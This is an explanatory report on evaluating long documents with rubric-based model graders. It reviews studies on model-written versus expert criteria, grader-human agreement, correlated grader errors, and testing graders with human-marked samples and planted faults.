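The researchers wrote their checks with the planted weaknesses in mind, so the perfect detection rate is unsurprising. The more informative result is that increasing the number of relevant checks from two to six caused no additional correct reports to fail. Opus's checks failed nearly all of the correct reports, mostly because they required content outside the task, such as a recommendation to close public access to the payroll files. However, the prompt did not tell Opus that recommendations were optional, and a security expert might reasonably have expected them.

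Changing the grader made little difference. The three models passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports when using the researchers' checks and 0% to 4.2% when using Opus's checks. All three are Claude models, so graders from different companies might differ more.

The scoring rule makes the effect of irrelevant checks look larger than it would be in a weighted rubric, because a report must pass every check and a single irrelevant one can fail every correct report. With another set of model-written checks, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

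The effect also appeared on RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written answers and summaries in which people had marked unsupported statements. Going from 3 general checks to 10 raised the share of faulty texts caught from 92.5% to 95.0%, but lowered the share of sound texts passed from 77.5% to 41.2%. One of the added checks forbade any conclusion that the source did not directly support, while the human annotators had accepted light inference.

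### Credit and blame for each check

Asgari and colleagues also measured which checks did useful work. They used the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that divides a joint result among the contributors by averaging each one's effect over every order in which they could join. Here, a report fails as soon as the first check it doesn't satisfy joins the rubric. Each unsatisfied check is equally likely to be first, so if a report fails the set of checks *F*, each check in the set receives

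$$\phi = \frac{1}{|F|}$$

and all other checks receive nothing. On a flawed report the share counts as credit, and on a correct report it counts as blame. Suppose a flawed report fails checks A and B. Each receives half a credit, and the rubric could lose either one and still catch the report. If another flawed report fails only A, then A receives a full credit, and deleting it would let that report pass.

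The method can't score a criterion that isn't in the rubric, but the same data can reveal a gap. If a report that people have labelled as flawed fails no criterion, either the grader made a mistake or the rubric is missing a criterion.

Asking a model to look for gaps in the checks without using labelled reports worked badly. Over four rounds, Opus looked for ambiguities in the researchers' checks and for flaws in reports that no check would catch. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. In one of these runs, checks that Opus had added caused more than half of the drop, and checks it had rewritten caused the rest.

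### Finding criteria in the source documents

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model-written rubric might lack a criterion. The model may never have generated the criterion, or it may have generated it and then left it out of the final list.

The researchers used legal tasks that involve reviewing company documents before a purchase or merger. Experts had written a rubric of 58 to 73 criteria for each task. The researchers developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, for which the system saw the instructions and documents but not the experts' rubric.

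GPT-5.6 Sol proposed candidate criteria freely in four separate runs. It also generated candidates by going through the contracts clause by clause, following people and companies from one document to another, and checking whether the analysis should mention each stated fact. A further step added missing figures and clause numbers to existing candidates. After the system removed duplicates, each task had 336 to 478 candidates.

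To measure coverage, software found the six candidates most similar to each expert criterion, and the model judged whether any of them stated the same requirement. The full pool covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. Adding a new way of searching the documents raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points during development, while generating more candidates in the existing ways raised it by at most 1.5.

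But a rubric with 400 criteria is hard to use, so the system ranked the candidates. The 60 highest-ranked covered 34.9% of the experts' criteria. In one task, the 362 candidates covered 63 of the experts' 73 criteria, but the top 60 covered only 23. When candidates were selected with the experts' rubric in view, 60 were enough to cover all 63, and 30 covered 57.

The ranking method probably explains much of this loss. It scored each candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours, so a requirement the model had written in many versions could fill several places near the top. A requirement that appeared only once ranked low, however important it was. Asking a model to prune the list didn't help, because the model removed useful criteria along with the others.

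The comparison shows how much a perfect selector could gain, but a real selector would not have the experts' rubric. The same model generated the candidates and judged the matches, without human checks, and there were only four test tasks. Still, the comparison suggests a sensible approach is to have a model search the documents in several ways and an expert select from the candidates. For the school-meals report, a search that follows each finding from the results to the recommendations might well produce the missing criterion.

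### Finding criteria by comparing attempts

Some gaps in a rubric become visible only when two pieces of work differ. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a "Total" column on one sheet of a spreadsheet, with the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are right and that no other sheet has changed.

One attempt has a formula in each row, while another has the same totals pasted in as fixed numbers. Both meet all three criteria, but if someone later corrects a monthly figure, only the first spreadsheet's total will update. Comparing the attempts shows that the rubric needs a criterion about live formulas.

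RubricCraft automates this comparison. Models attempt the task, a grader applies the rubric to every attempt, and another model looks for important differences that no criterion covers. The system then adds or rewrites criteria and grades again.

The researchers tested the resulting rubrics on 259 spreadsheet tasks, each attempted by three models. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the relevant cells matched a reference solution. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a model had written from the task and the original spreadsheet.

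Most of this improvement did not come from comparing attempts. RubricCraft wrote its initial rubrics with access to the changes in the reference solution, and these rubrics performed about as well as the revised ones. The main test also used only one attempt per task to revise each rubric.

A separate test with attempts from three models is better evidence for the idea. Comparing the attempts led to changes in 29 rubrics, and on 27 of those tasks the share of required fixes that the rubric covered rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. AI reviewers judged 11 of 19 such revisions to be improvements and 4 to be harmful. Some revisions made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. Comparing attempts also can't reveal a requirement that every attempt misses.

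Tkachenko and colleagues' method needs only one response. A model writes a response that satisfies the current rubric, a reviewer lists what it still lacks, and another request turns the valid gaps into new criteria. The instructions exclude gaps that matter only for that response's approach. A school-meals report written to meet all 20 criteria could still recommend something its results don't support, and a reviewer who knows programme evaluation would probably notice.

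### Criteria written by models and by experts

Models are better at naming general qualities than specific requirements. In *Learning to Judge* (2026), Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi asked five models to write criteria for four kinds of text that people had already rated using their own criteria. Averaged over models and prompts, about 87% of the model-written criteria for chatbot answers and dialogue matched a human criterion, compared with about 68% for biomedical summaries and 55% for news summaries.

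These figures measure how many of the models' criteria had a human counterpart, but not how many human criteria the models missed. The human lists were also short and general, with items such as coherence and fluency, and the models are from the GPT-4o era.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) measured missed criteria directly. A small model, Qwen3-14B, wrote criteria for medical questions from HealthBench, and software compared them with physicians' criteria for the same questions. At the stricter of two thresholds, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no close match in the model's list. Showing the model physicians' criteria for similar questions reduced this to 41%. These rates are high enough to suggest that the software compared wording rather than meaning, so it may have counted some paraphrases as missed.

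One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit. The physicians' 14 criteria included credit for advice to raise the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, and a deduction for suggesting manoeuvres that a woman in labour cannot perform on herself. The model's first list included neither of these specific points and contained mostly general ones about urgency and transfer.

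The model also gave some criteria the wrong sign. It assigned −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so a good response would lose points for meeting it. Such errors may help explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under the model's first lists but 0.366 under the physicians' criteria.

In a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, cited in the survey by Chen and colleagues, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved graders' accuracy by 27% on average. Examples of expert work can also help. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model's initial rubrics gave model-written text an average score of 7.6 and expert writing 3.4. After several revisions based on cases where the rubrics had favoured the model's text, the averages were 2.7 for the model and 5.0 for the experts. But the revisions also introduced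 a new fault, because the revised rubrics rewarded sections that read like miniature papers.

Expert rubrics take time to write. Ruan and colleagues' experts needed more than ten hours for the one on summarising legal cases. That much work is reasonable for a rubric that will grade hundreds of summaries, but rarely for one that will grade a single report.

### The costs of a longer rubric

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* advises rubric writers to cover every aspect of an ideal response and to avoid penalising the same error twice. In practice, following one piece of advice can make it harder to follow the other. The paper sets no standard number of criteria.

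In the spreadsheet study, the rubrics written from the task alone were 4.9 times as long as RubricCraft's and covered more of the required fixes (57% compared with 46%). But they also contradicted more of the values in the reference solutions (14.0% compared with 2.6%).

Redundant criteria give a single issue too much weight. When Qwen3-14B was given physicians' criteria as examples, it wrote a more specific list for the woman in labour, but one criterion rewarded advice to transfer her to a larger hospital and another penalised failing to stress the transfer. A response that left out this advice would miss the reward and also incur the penalty.

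More criteria also mean more chances for a wrong verdict. If each verdict is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all the verdicts for a 20-criterion rubric will be right 36% of the time. With 40 criteria, that falls to 13%.

Adding the right criterion may still change the score very little. If the school-meals rubric gains a criterion on whether the recommendations follow from the results, with the same weight as the others, the report's score falls from 12/20 (60%) to 12/21 (57%). With a weight of five, it falls to 12/25 (48%). Adding five irrelevant criteria that the report doesn't meet, such as a comparison with programmes abroad, would also lower it to 48%. For a fault this serious, a separate rule is clearer, such as failing any report with unsupported recommendations.

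### An open question about unlisted faults

A rubric can also include a question about anything the other criteria leave out. The best evidence for this comes from Asgari and colleagues, who added one more real weakness to each of the 12 inventories. A report that had been correct now omitted something the researchers had not anticipated when they wrote their original six checks. Those checks caught none of the 12 omissions.

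The researchers then showed Opus 36 reports from four of the systems, each labelled as a pass or a fail, and asked it to revise a set of checks it had written earlier. One new check tested whether the report mentioned every weakness in the inventory, except those covered by other checks and a few optional items. With the revised rubric, Sonnet caught all 12 omissions and Haiku caught 11. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to between 80.6% and 83.3%, and none of the checks added in this round failed a correct report.

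A general question about missing content was easy to answer here. The only inventory that the paper prints in full has seven lines, so a grader could compare the report with each one. In the study of clinical notes, where the source was a whole consultation, such a question did little better than chance. With a long source, listing its facts first is probably safer.

The 12 cases also tested only omissions, so they don't show whether a model asked an open question would notice a recommendation that contradicts the results. A very broad question seems unlikely to be enough, since Sonnet missed every omission when asked only whether the report was correct.

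Models can easily lose open questions when they revise a rubric. In later rounds without labelled reports, Opus removed the open-question check from nearly every system's rubric, calling it "vague" in one of its notes. The share of unanticipated omissions caught fell to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another. Sonnet kept the check but turned it into a closed list of expected items, which also reduced the share to 25.0%. In all the revision experiments on these reports, models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had been the only check to catch some flawed report, and only 2 had ever failed a correct one. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend protecting checks that come from people or labelled examples against automatic changes.

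Their open check counted towards the grade like any other. For the school-meals report, it might be better to leave the open check out of the score. The grader could name the most serious problem that no criterion covers and quote the relevant passages, and a person could decide whether it is real. If the same problem appears in several reports, the rubric's author can add a criterion for it.

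## How closely model graders agree with human graders

Most organisations compare a model grader's output with that of qualified people before using the model without human review. Close agreement makes it likely that most of the model's verdicts are right, but it is weaker evidence that the model checked everything. The model may overlook the same things as the human graders, or it may miss a rare fault that hardly affects average agreement.

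### Agreement on single criteria

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the closest agreement between model and human graders. The benchmark tests research reports against criteria that a model wrote from Wikipedia pages. To meet a criterion, a report must cover one relationship between two subjects. One criterion for a report on early dungeon games concerned the graphical tiles in later versions of the game Hack. The report discussed such tiles only in a different game, so it did not meet the criterion.

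The researchers compared three graders with human labels on 3,695 verdicts from 12 reports. Two annotators labelled each criterion without seeing each other's labels or any model's verdict, and a third settled their disagreements.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses human-written criteria for 101 research questions. Some criteria cover things the question never mentions but a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Nine expert annotators provided the reference verdicts for 303 reports from OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's research systems.

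Graders in both studies chose between "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied". The table gives macro-F1 for these three levels and for a yes/no version in which "partially satisfied" counts as "not satisfied". The ranges for ResearchRubrics cover the three research systems.

| Study | Grader | Yes/no | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRBench Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| DRBench Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.87 | 0.63 |
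| DRBench Pro | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| ResearchRubrics | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |
| ResearchRubrics | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| ResearchRubrics | GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |

Both studies used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader, and it agreed with human graders much more closely in DRBench Pro. The difference probably comes mainly from the criteria, because it is easier to check for a narrow fact than to assess a requirement that takes judgement. In ResearchRubrics, model graders and experts disagreed slightly more often on criteria about references and synthesizing information than on other criteria, and less often on mandatory criteria than on optional ones. A grader's accuracy on one rubric is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

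The reports in ResearchRubrics also varied in length. Reports from Google's system averaged about 7,500 words and Perplexity's about 1,800, yet all three graders agreed with the experts slightly better on Google's. Length alone evidently did not greatly reduce agreement, but the comparison can't rule out a smaller effect, because the systems also differed in how many criteria their reports met, which influences macro-F1.

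The wording of the criteria had a larger effect. Adding short examples to the criteria raised yes/no macro-F1 by 0.01 to 0.03, while having a model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 0.2. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning or emphasis. If so, the model graders may have applied the new wording correctly and still disagreed with experts who had used the original.

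### Yes/no and three-level verdicts

Macro-F1 was higher with yes/no verdicts than with three-level verdicts for every grader in both studies. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good reports from bad ones. But the researchers obtained the yes/no verdicts by merging two of the three levels after grading, so the scores rose because some disagreements no longer counted, not because the graders read the reports more accurately.

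An invented example with 100 criteria gives figures close to those in ResearchRubrics:

| Experts' verdict | Grader: satisfied | Grader: partially | Grader: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (50) | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| Partially satisfied (20) | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Not satisfied (30) | 6 | 8 | 16 |

With three levels, the grader agrees with the experts on 60 criteria, and macro-F1 is 0.53. Merging "partially" with "not satisfied" raises agreement to 74 criteria and macro-F1 to 0.74. The whole gain comes from the 14 criteria on which the grader and the experts were split between those two levels.

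The nine criteria that the experts considered partly met and the grader passed are the most relevant to completeness, because the grader may have checked only part of each one. Both methods count them as errors, but the yes/no figures combine them with the six criteria that the grader passed although the report did not meet them at all. The three-level verdicts are therefore worth keeping to identify what a grader gets wrong, even if the final score uses only two levels.

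Merging three levels into yes/no verdicts can also change which grader looks better. In DRBench Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro was ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max with yes/no verdicts but well behind with three levels. Reporting only the yes/no result would hide that DeepSeek was worse at recognising partial coverage.

### Endorsing a verdict and grading independently

Studies that use model graders sometimes also have people check the grading. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) evaluated DualGraph, a research system running on GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, using the recommended graders for four benchmarks, and ran a human evaluation to validate the grading. The strength of such a check depends on whether people grade the reports independently or see the model's verdicts first and say only whether they agree.

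Asking annotators whether they endorse a model's verdict is a weaker test than having them grade independently, particularly for overlooked passages. Suppose the model fails the school-meals report because it "does not say how many schools left the study". An annotator grading independently has to look for that number, but one who has already read the model's verdict and reason can accept them without searching the 12,000-word report. In borderline cases, people may also accept a verdict they would not have chosen themselves.

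If a grader is right on a share *a* of criteria, and an annotator endorses every right verdict but notices only a share *d* of the wrong ones, the share endorsed is

$$a + (1-a)(1-d)$$

If a grader is right 80% of the time, an annotator who notices half of its errors would endorse 90% of its verdicts.

Requiring five endorsements makes the test stricter if the annotators notice errors independently. If each misses half of the wrong verdicts, only 3% would get past all five (0.5<sup>5</sup>), and the share endorsed would fall to about 81%. The requirement helps much less if the same plausible reason persuades everyone. It also lowers the endorsement rate of good graders, because five annotators who each endorse 97% of right verdicts would all endorse only 86% of them. A unanimous endorsement rate of 86% could therefore come from a nearly perfect grader or from one whose mistakes look convincing.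 The independent labels in DRBench Pro avoid this uncertainty.

### Whole marks on student essays

Agreement has been weaker on university essays, which usually receive one overall mark. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a Cambridge-led project, covers 761 psychology essays that 125 students submitted for real assessments at three UK universities. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 marked them from 0 to 100. The researchers tried 27 prompts per model and used the best for each. The table compares the models' combined marks with the official ones.

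| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Agreement on degree class ranged from 35% to 65% across the models and universities. The combined marks matched the official class only 44% of the time, weighted by the number of essays. This figure may be slightly too high because the results include the 153 essays used to choose the prompts.

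Erratic marking did not cause the disagreement. When the models marked 100 essays again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%.

All three models gave too many middling marks. On average, they scored an essay with an official mark of 75 several points lower, and one with a mark of 50 several points higher. The spread of their marks was 47% to 82% of that of the human marks. If a grader halved each mark's distance from 60, an essay that deserves 76, a first-class mark in the UK, would get 68, an upper second. Only work that deserves at least 80 would still get a first. According to the University of Cambridge (2026), project leader Deborah Talmi warns that relying heavily on current models would make marks more uniform and underrate brilliant work.

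Overlooked content could produce this bunching. Collot and colleagues showed that differences between documents' rubric scores shrink when a grader misses some faults and reports others that don't exist. But a grader that noticed everything and avoided extreme marks would produce the same pattern, and a single overall mark isn't enough to tell which happened. The models' marks also rose with essay length and range of vocabulary, while the human marks had almost no relationship with either, so the models may have given some credit for style that the human markers did not.

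Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, compared marks on separate criteria as well as totals. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words, and tried four ways of prompting each model. The rubric had seven criteria, and the researchers combined the marks using the original assignment's weights.

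| Model mark minus human mark | Overall mark | Single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 50 essays, by model and prompt | −3.6 to +7.3 | −8.0 to +16.1 |
| Individual essays | −24 to +21 | up to −37 to +40 |

The average overall marks look reasonable, but the errors on individual essays are large, and those on single criteria are even larger. The largest average difference was on the "Content" criterion, where GPT-4o gave 16.1 points more than the human markers under one prompt. The widest range for individual essays was on "Organisation". A university that checked only average totals could conclude that a model marks about as people do, although students would get quite different feedback on their strengths and weaknesses.

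Showing the models examples of human marks, with or without written feedback, helped only modestly and inconsistently. Kay and colleagues suspect that the rubric contributed to the bunching, because adjacent levels sometimes differ only in words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding". Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini Pro 3 with human markers on structured questions, essays and scientific plots. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, they concluded that the validity of the marking depends on how well the work can be tied to stated criteria.

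Cardiff University (2026) presented the 50-essay study as evidence that generative AI cannot replace human markers. The study covered only two versions of ChatGPT and one assignment, which is too little to support that claim, especially as newer models are now available. OpRaise's results differed across three universities, which is a better reason for caution because even a good result at one institution may not hold at the next.

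### Graders that agree with one another

Taking a majority vote of several graders is a good way to correct one grader's errors only if the graders make different mistakes. In the OpRaise study, the models agreed with one another much more closely than with the human markers. Quadratic weighted kappa was above 0.74 for every pair of models, and combining their marks did not remove the bunching in the middle.

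*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied shared errors in more detail, using 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from nine datasets with human judgements. The language models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their developers' cheaper ranges. It also included two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

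On the two datasets with yes/no criteria, the language models matched the human verdict on 70% to 80% of pairs. The other seven datasets use ordinal criteria, which have several ordered levels, and the table gives their quadratic weighted kappa. The first two columns of figures are averages for the three language models and Jev, and the last compares each human rater with the average of the others.

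| Dataset | Texts | Graders with one another | Graders with human labels | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| FED-Turn | Single turns in dialogues | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED-Dialogue | Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HelpSteer2 | Chatbot replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| LFQA | Answers to general questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
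| USR-TC | Dialogue replies | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| USR-PC | Dialogue replies | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On all seven, the graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels. These figures come from per-criterion grading, but the pattern also held in whole-rubric grading, with more reasoning, and with the developers' more expensive models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Grading each criterion separately may improve a grader's verdicts, but it evidently doesn't make different graders' errors independent.

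Rao and Callison-Burch then examined Jev's most confident wrong verdicts. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The researchers also simulated a system that keeps a decision model's confident verdicts and passes the rest to a language model. Even when they used the human labels to choose the best confidence cut-off, the system beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 percentage points.

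A panel of models may repeat one model's oversight, and an invented example shows why. Three graders each miss 30% of the faults in a set of reports. In the first case, their errors are independent. In the second, a quarter of the faults are so hard to notice that all three miss them, and each independently misses about 7% of the rest.

| Share of faults missed | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
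|---|---|---|
| By one grader | 30% | 30% |
| By a majority of the three | 21.6% | 26.0% |
| By all three | 2.7% | 25.0% |

When graders share errors, a majority vote of three finds only a few more faults than a single grader would. The third grader also misses almost all the faults that the majority misses, so a rule that sends only disputed verdicts for human review would not catch them.

However, the models may all differ from the human labels in the same way without having overlooked anything. On six of the seven ordinal datasets, the language models and Jev gave lower ratings on average than the people did. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that unstated rating conventions could cause this, for example if the human raters were used to being generous. The human raters had also followed each dataset's original instructions, while the models received a rubric that the researchers had written.

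By contrast, the strong graders that Peng and colleagues compared shared at most about a fifth of their errors. Their criteria were yes/no, and the human labels were carefully checked, which reduced false shared errors because a wrong label makes every correct grader appear to make the same mistake. The 96.0% also covers only a decision model's most confident errors, whereas Peng and colleagues counted all errors. The overlap in errors therefore seems to vary a great deal with the task, and anyone planning to use several models should measure it on their own documents.

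### High agreement despite a missed fault

Overall agreement can be high even if a model grader misses every violation of one criterion. Suppose people and a model both grade 100 reports on school-meals programmes against 20 criteria. One criterion is "the report names no individual children", and three reports break it. The model passes all 100 reports on this criterion. On the other 19 criteria, it is right 95% of the time, and 60% of the correct verdicts are "met". The table compares this model with one that finds all three violations and is otherwise identical.

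| Measure | Misses all three violations | Finds all three violations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all 2,000 verdicts | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| Macro-F1 on all 2,000 verdicts | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Agreement on this criterion | 97% | 100% |
| Detection rate on this criterion | 0% | 100% |

Only the detection rate for this criterion shows that the grader never finds the fault. The failure isn't visible in either overall measure. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", but not to each criterion, so three missed violations among more than 700 other unmet criteria barely change the score. Agreement on this criterion doesn't show the failure either, because it is 97%, higher than the grader's average on the other criteria.

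The published figures give average accuracy over many criteria, which is useful for comparing graders but doesn't show whether a grader can check any particular criterion. The DRBench Pro comparison tested each criterion on only one report, because its 12 reports came from different domains and each had its own criteria. ResearchRubrics tested each criterion on three reports. Even with a fixed rubric, a small sample may contain no example of a rare fault. If 3% of reports name a child, there is a 69% chance that 12 randomly chosen reports will include no such case (0.97<sup>12</sup>).

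A grader can match some human labels without reading the document. For HelpSteer2, Rao and Callison-Burch found that always predicting the same ratings, whatever the reply, matched 60.0% of the human labels exactly, while the three language models matched between 39.2% and 54.6%. For LFQA, a method that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1%. The language models, which were given the answers, matched 65.0% to 71.6%, and none differed significantly from that method. Every agreement study should include such a comparison, because 70% agreement may look respectable even when a method that ignores the text does almost as well.

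### Disagreement between people

Human markers also disagree with each other, so even a perfect grader would not agree with them completely. In DRBench Pro, the two independent labels had a high Cohen's kappa of 0.84 before the third annotator settled the differences. People agreed much less on the ordinal datasets. On four of the six ordinal datasets with several raters, the model graders agreed with the human labels more closely than one rater agreed with the others. This doesn't show that the models are better judges, partly because the labels average more ratings than the marks used to test each rater, which makes the labels less noisy.

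The method of combining human ratings can also affect measured agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the average rating to the nearest level, with halves rounded up. On ELLIPSE, 46.8% of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels, so this rule raised the labels by about a quarter of a level on average. That explains part of why the models appeared to grade these essays more harshly than humans did.

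Inconsistent human marking can also make a grader's marks seem bunched. Suppose a human mark consists of the essay's true quality plus a random error by the marker, and let *R* be the correlation between two independent markers. A perfect grader would give only the true quality, so its marks would vary less than the human ones:

$$\frac{\text{spread of a perfect grader's marks}}{\text{spread of human marks}} = \sqrt{R}$$

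If the correlation between human markers, *R*, is 0.6, the ratio is 0.77. In OpRaise, Claude's ratio at Nottingham was 0.82, so random human error could explain all of its bunching. Gemini's ratio at Cambridge was 0.47, which random human error could fully explain only if *R* were as low as 0.22. OpRaise describes agreement between essay markers as often moderate, and the official marks had also gone through moderation, so most of Gemini's bunching is probably real.

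The same reasoning applies to the 50 bioscience essays, each marked by only one person. For every extra point in the human mark, a perfect grader's mark would rise by *R* points on average, or 0.6 in this example. In Kay and colleagues' analysis, the models' marks rose by only 0.04. Unreliable human marks can't plausibly explain a difference that large, although the researchers acknowledge that a consensus of several markers would have been a fairer reference.

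Human errors can make a model grader look worse or better than it is. Suppose the model and a human marker are each right on 90% of yes/no criteria. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82%, which understates the model's accuracy. If they never make an error on the same criterion, they agree on 80%. If they always make the same errors, they agree on 100%, although one verdict in ten is wrong. Shared errors are a concern for long documents because a tired marker and a model can both easily miss a detail, such as the number of schools that left a study, when it appears in the middle of the costs section. If both then mark that criterion "not met", their shared error counts as agreement.

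## Checking and correcting a grader with human-marked samples and planted errors

Published agreement figures describe other people's rubrics and documents. An organisation that wants to know what its own grader misses has to test it on its own documents, roughly in this order:

1. Two qualified people mark a sample of documents independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and then settle their differences.
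2. Whoever chooses the sample includes documents that break the rarer criteria, and makes sure that some of the evidence lies in late sections.
3. For each criterion, someone counts the faults that the grader found, the faults it missed and its false alarms.
4. The rubric's author rewrites the criteria that caused errors, or changes the prompt.
5. The revised grader and the human markers both mark fresh documents that played no part in the revision.
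6. The organisation repeats the test when the model, the prompt, the rubric or the kind of document changes.

### An error table for each criterion

Suppose people mark 60 reports on school-meals programmes. The table compares their verdicts on four criteria with the grader's. The figures are invented.

| Criterion | Reports that fail it | Failures found | Reports that meet it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
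| States sample size and dates of data collection | 18 | 7 | 42 | 1 |
| Says how many schools left the study | 20 | 19 | 40 | 12 |
| Covers all major costs | 15 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Names no individual children | 2 | 2 | 58 | 0 |

The grader agrees with the markers on 84% of these 240 verdicts, but its errors differ by row and need different remedies. If most of the 11 missed failures in the first row are reports that give the sample size without the dates, the grader is checking only part of the criterion, and a separate verdict on each part should help. In the second row, the grader's main error is to fail reports that do give the number, so it is overlooking a passage. It helps if the markers note where they found the evidence, because if all 12 overlooked sentences come after the same point in the text, the software is probably cutting the reports short. For the third row, the author could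 attach a list of the costs.

Such a table can't reveal a rubric gap, so the markers should also write down any serious fault that no criterion covers.

### How many faults to check

The grader found both reports that named a child, but two successes prove very little. If it misses a share *p* of such faults, its chance of finding all of *n* independent faults is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence:

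$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation on the right, known as the rule of three, works well for *n* above about 30.

| Faults checked, none missed | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Zero misses in 300 checks puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 1%. One miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%, and three to about 2.6%.

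All 300 checks must involve a real fault. If people check 300 randomly chosen verdicts and 5% of the criteria are unmet, the sample contains about 15 faults. A grader that found all 15 could still be missing up to 18% of faults. If 3% of reports violate a criterion, finding 300 violations would take about 10,000 reports, so a random sample is a poor way to test criteria that are rarely violated.

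The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. Someone who has read a 12,000-word report to mark one criterion can mark the other 19 with little extra effort, so it is tempting to collect 300 verdicts from 15 reports. But errors within a report tend to go together. If each report supplies *k* verdicts and the correlation between errors in the same report is *ρ*, then *n* verdicts are worth about

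$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 verdicts per report and a correlation of only 0.05, 300 checks count as about 154, and the limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to 2%.

### Revising the grader and testing it again

A revised prompt may improve grading only on the documents used to revise it. In the study of clinical notes with missing facts, the gains from one automatic prompt search disappeared on unseen notes. Three published attempts to make a grader agree more closely with human marks differ in how well they guard against this.

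Menon, Edwards and colleagues, in *Using Generative AI to Enhance Community Support for Alternative Grading Practices*, used Gemini to score 30 short guides to alternative ways of grading students. The project's maintainer first scored five sections of each guide from 0 to 5. The researchers then wrote eight versions of a prompt, ran each version five times on every guide, and took the most common score. With the final version, Gemini's scores were within one point of the maintainer's for 128 of 150 sections (85.3%).

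They tuned and tested on the same 30 guides, so this figure doesn't show how the prompt would do on new ones. The history of the revisions is also a reason for caution:

| Prompt version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within one point (of 150) | 111 | 113 | 121 | 128 | 128 | 129 | 116 | 128 |

Results clearly improved over the first four versions. After that, revisions mostly moved errors from one section to another. Between versions 6 and 8, for example, the number of "Solution" sections within one point fell from 26 to 21.

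"Within one point" is also a loose standard. The maintainer scored all 30 "Problem" sections between 3 and 5, so a grader that always gave a 4 would have been within one point every time. Gemini was within one point on 28. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that accounts for how much the scores vary, was only 0.10 for that section and 0.69 overall.

One of the prompt revisions is useful for partial checks. Early prompts gave too much credit to implementation sections that named one or two activities among general advice. Menon and colleagues reduced this overscoring by adding a test of whether any meaningful strategies would remain without the general advice.

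The disagreements also led the maintainer to correct 3 of the 150 reference scores. Correcting human mistakes is sensible, but if people recheck only the scores that differ from the grader's, the reference scores will drift towards the grader's. They should also recheck some of the scores that match.

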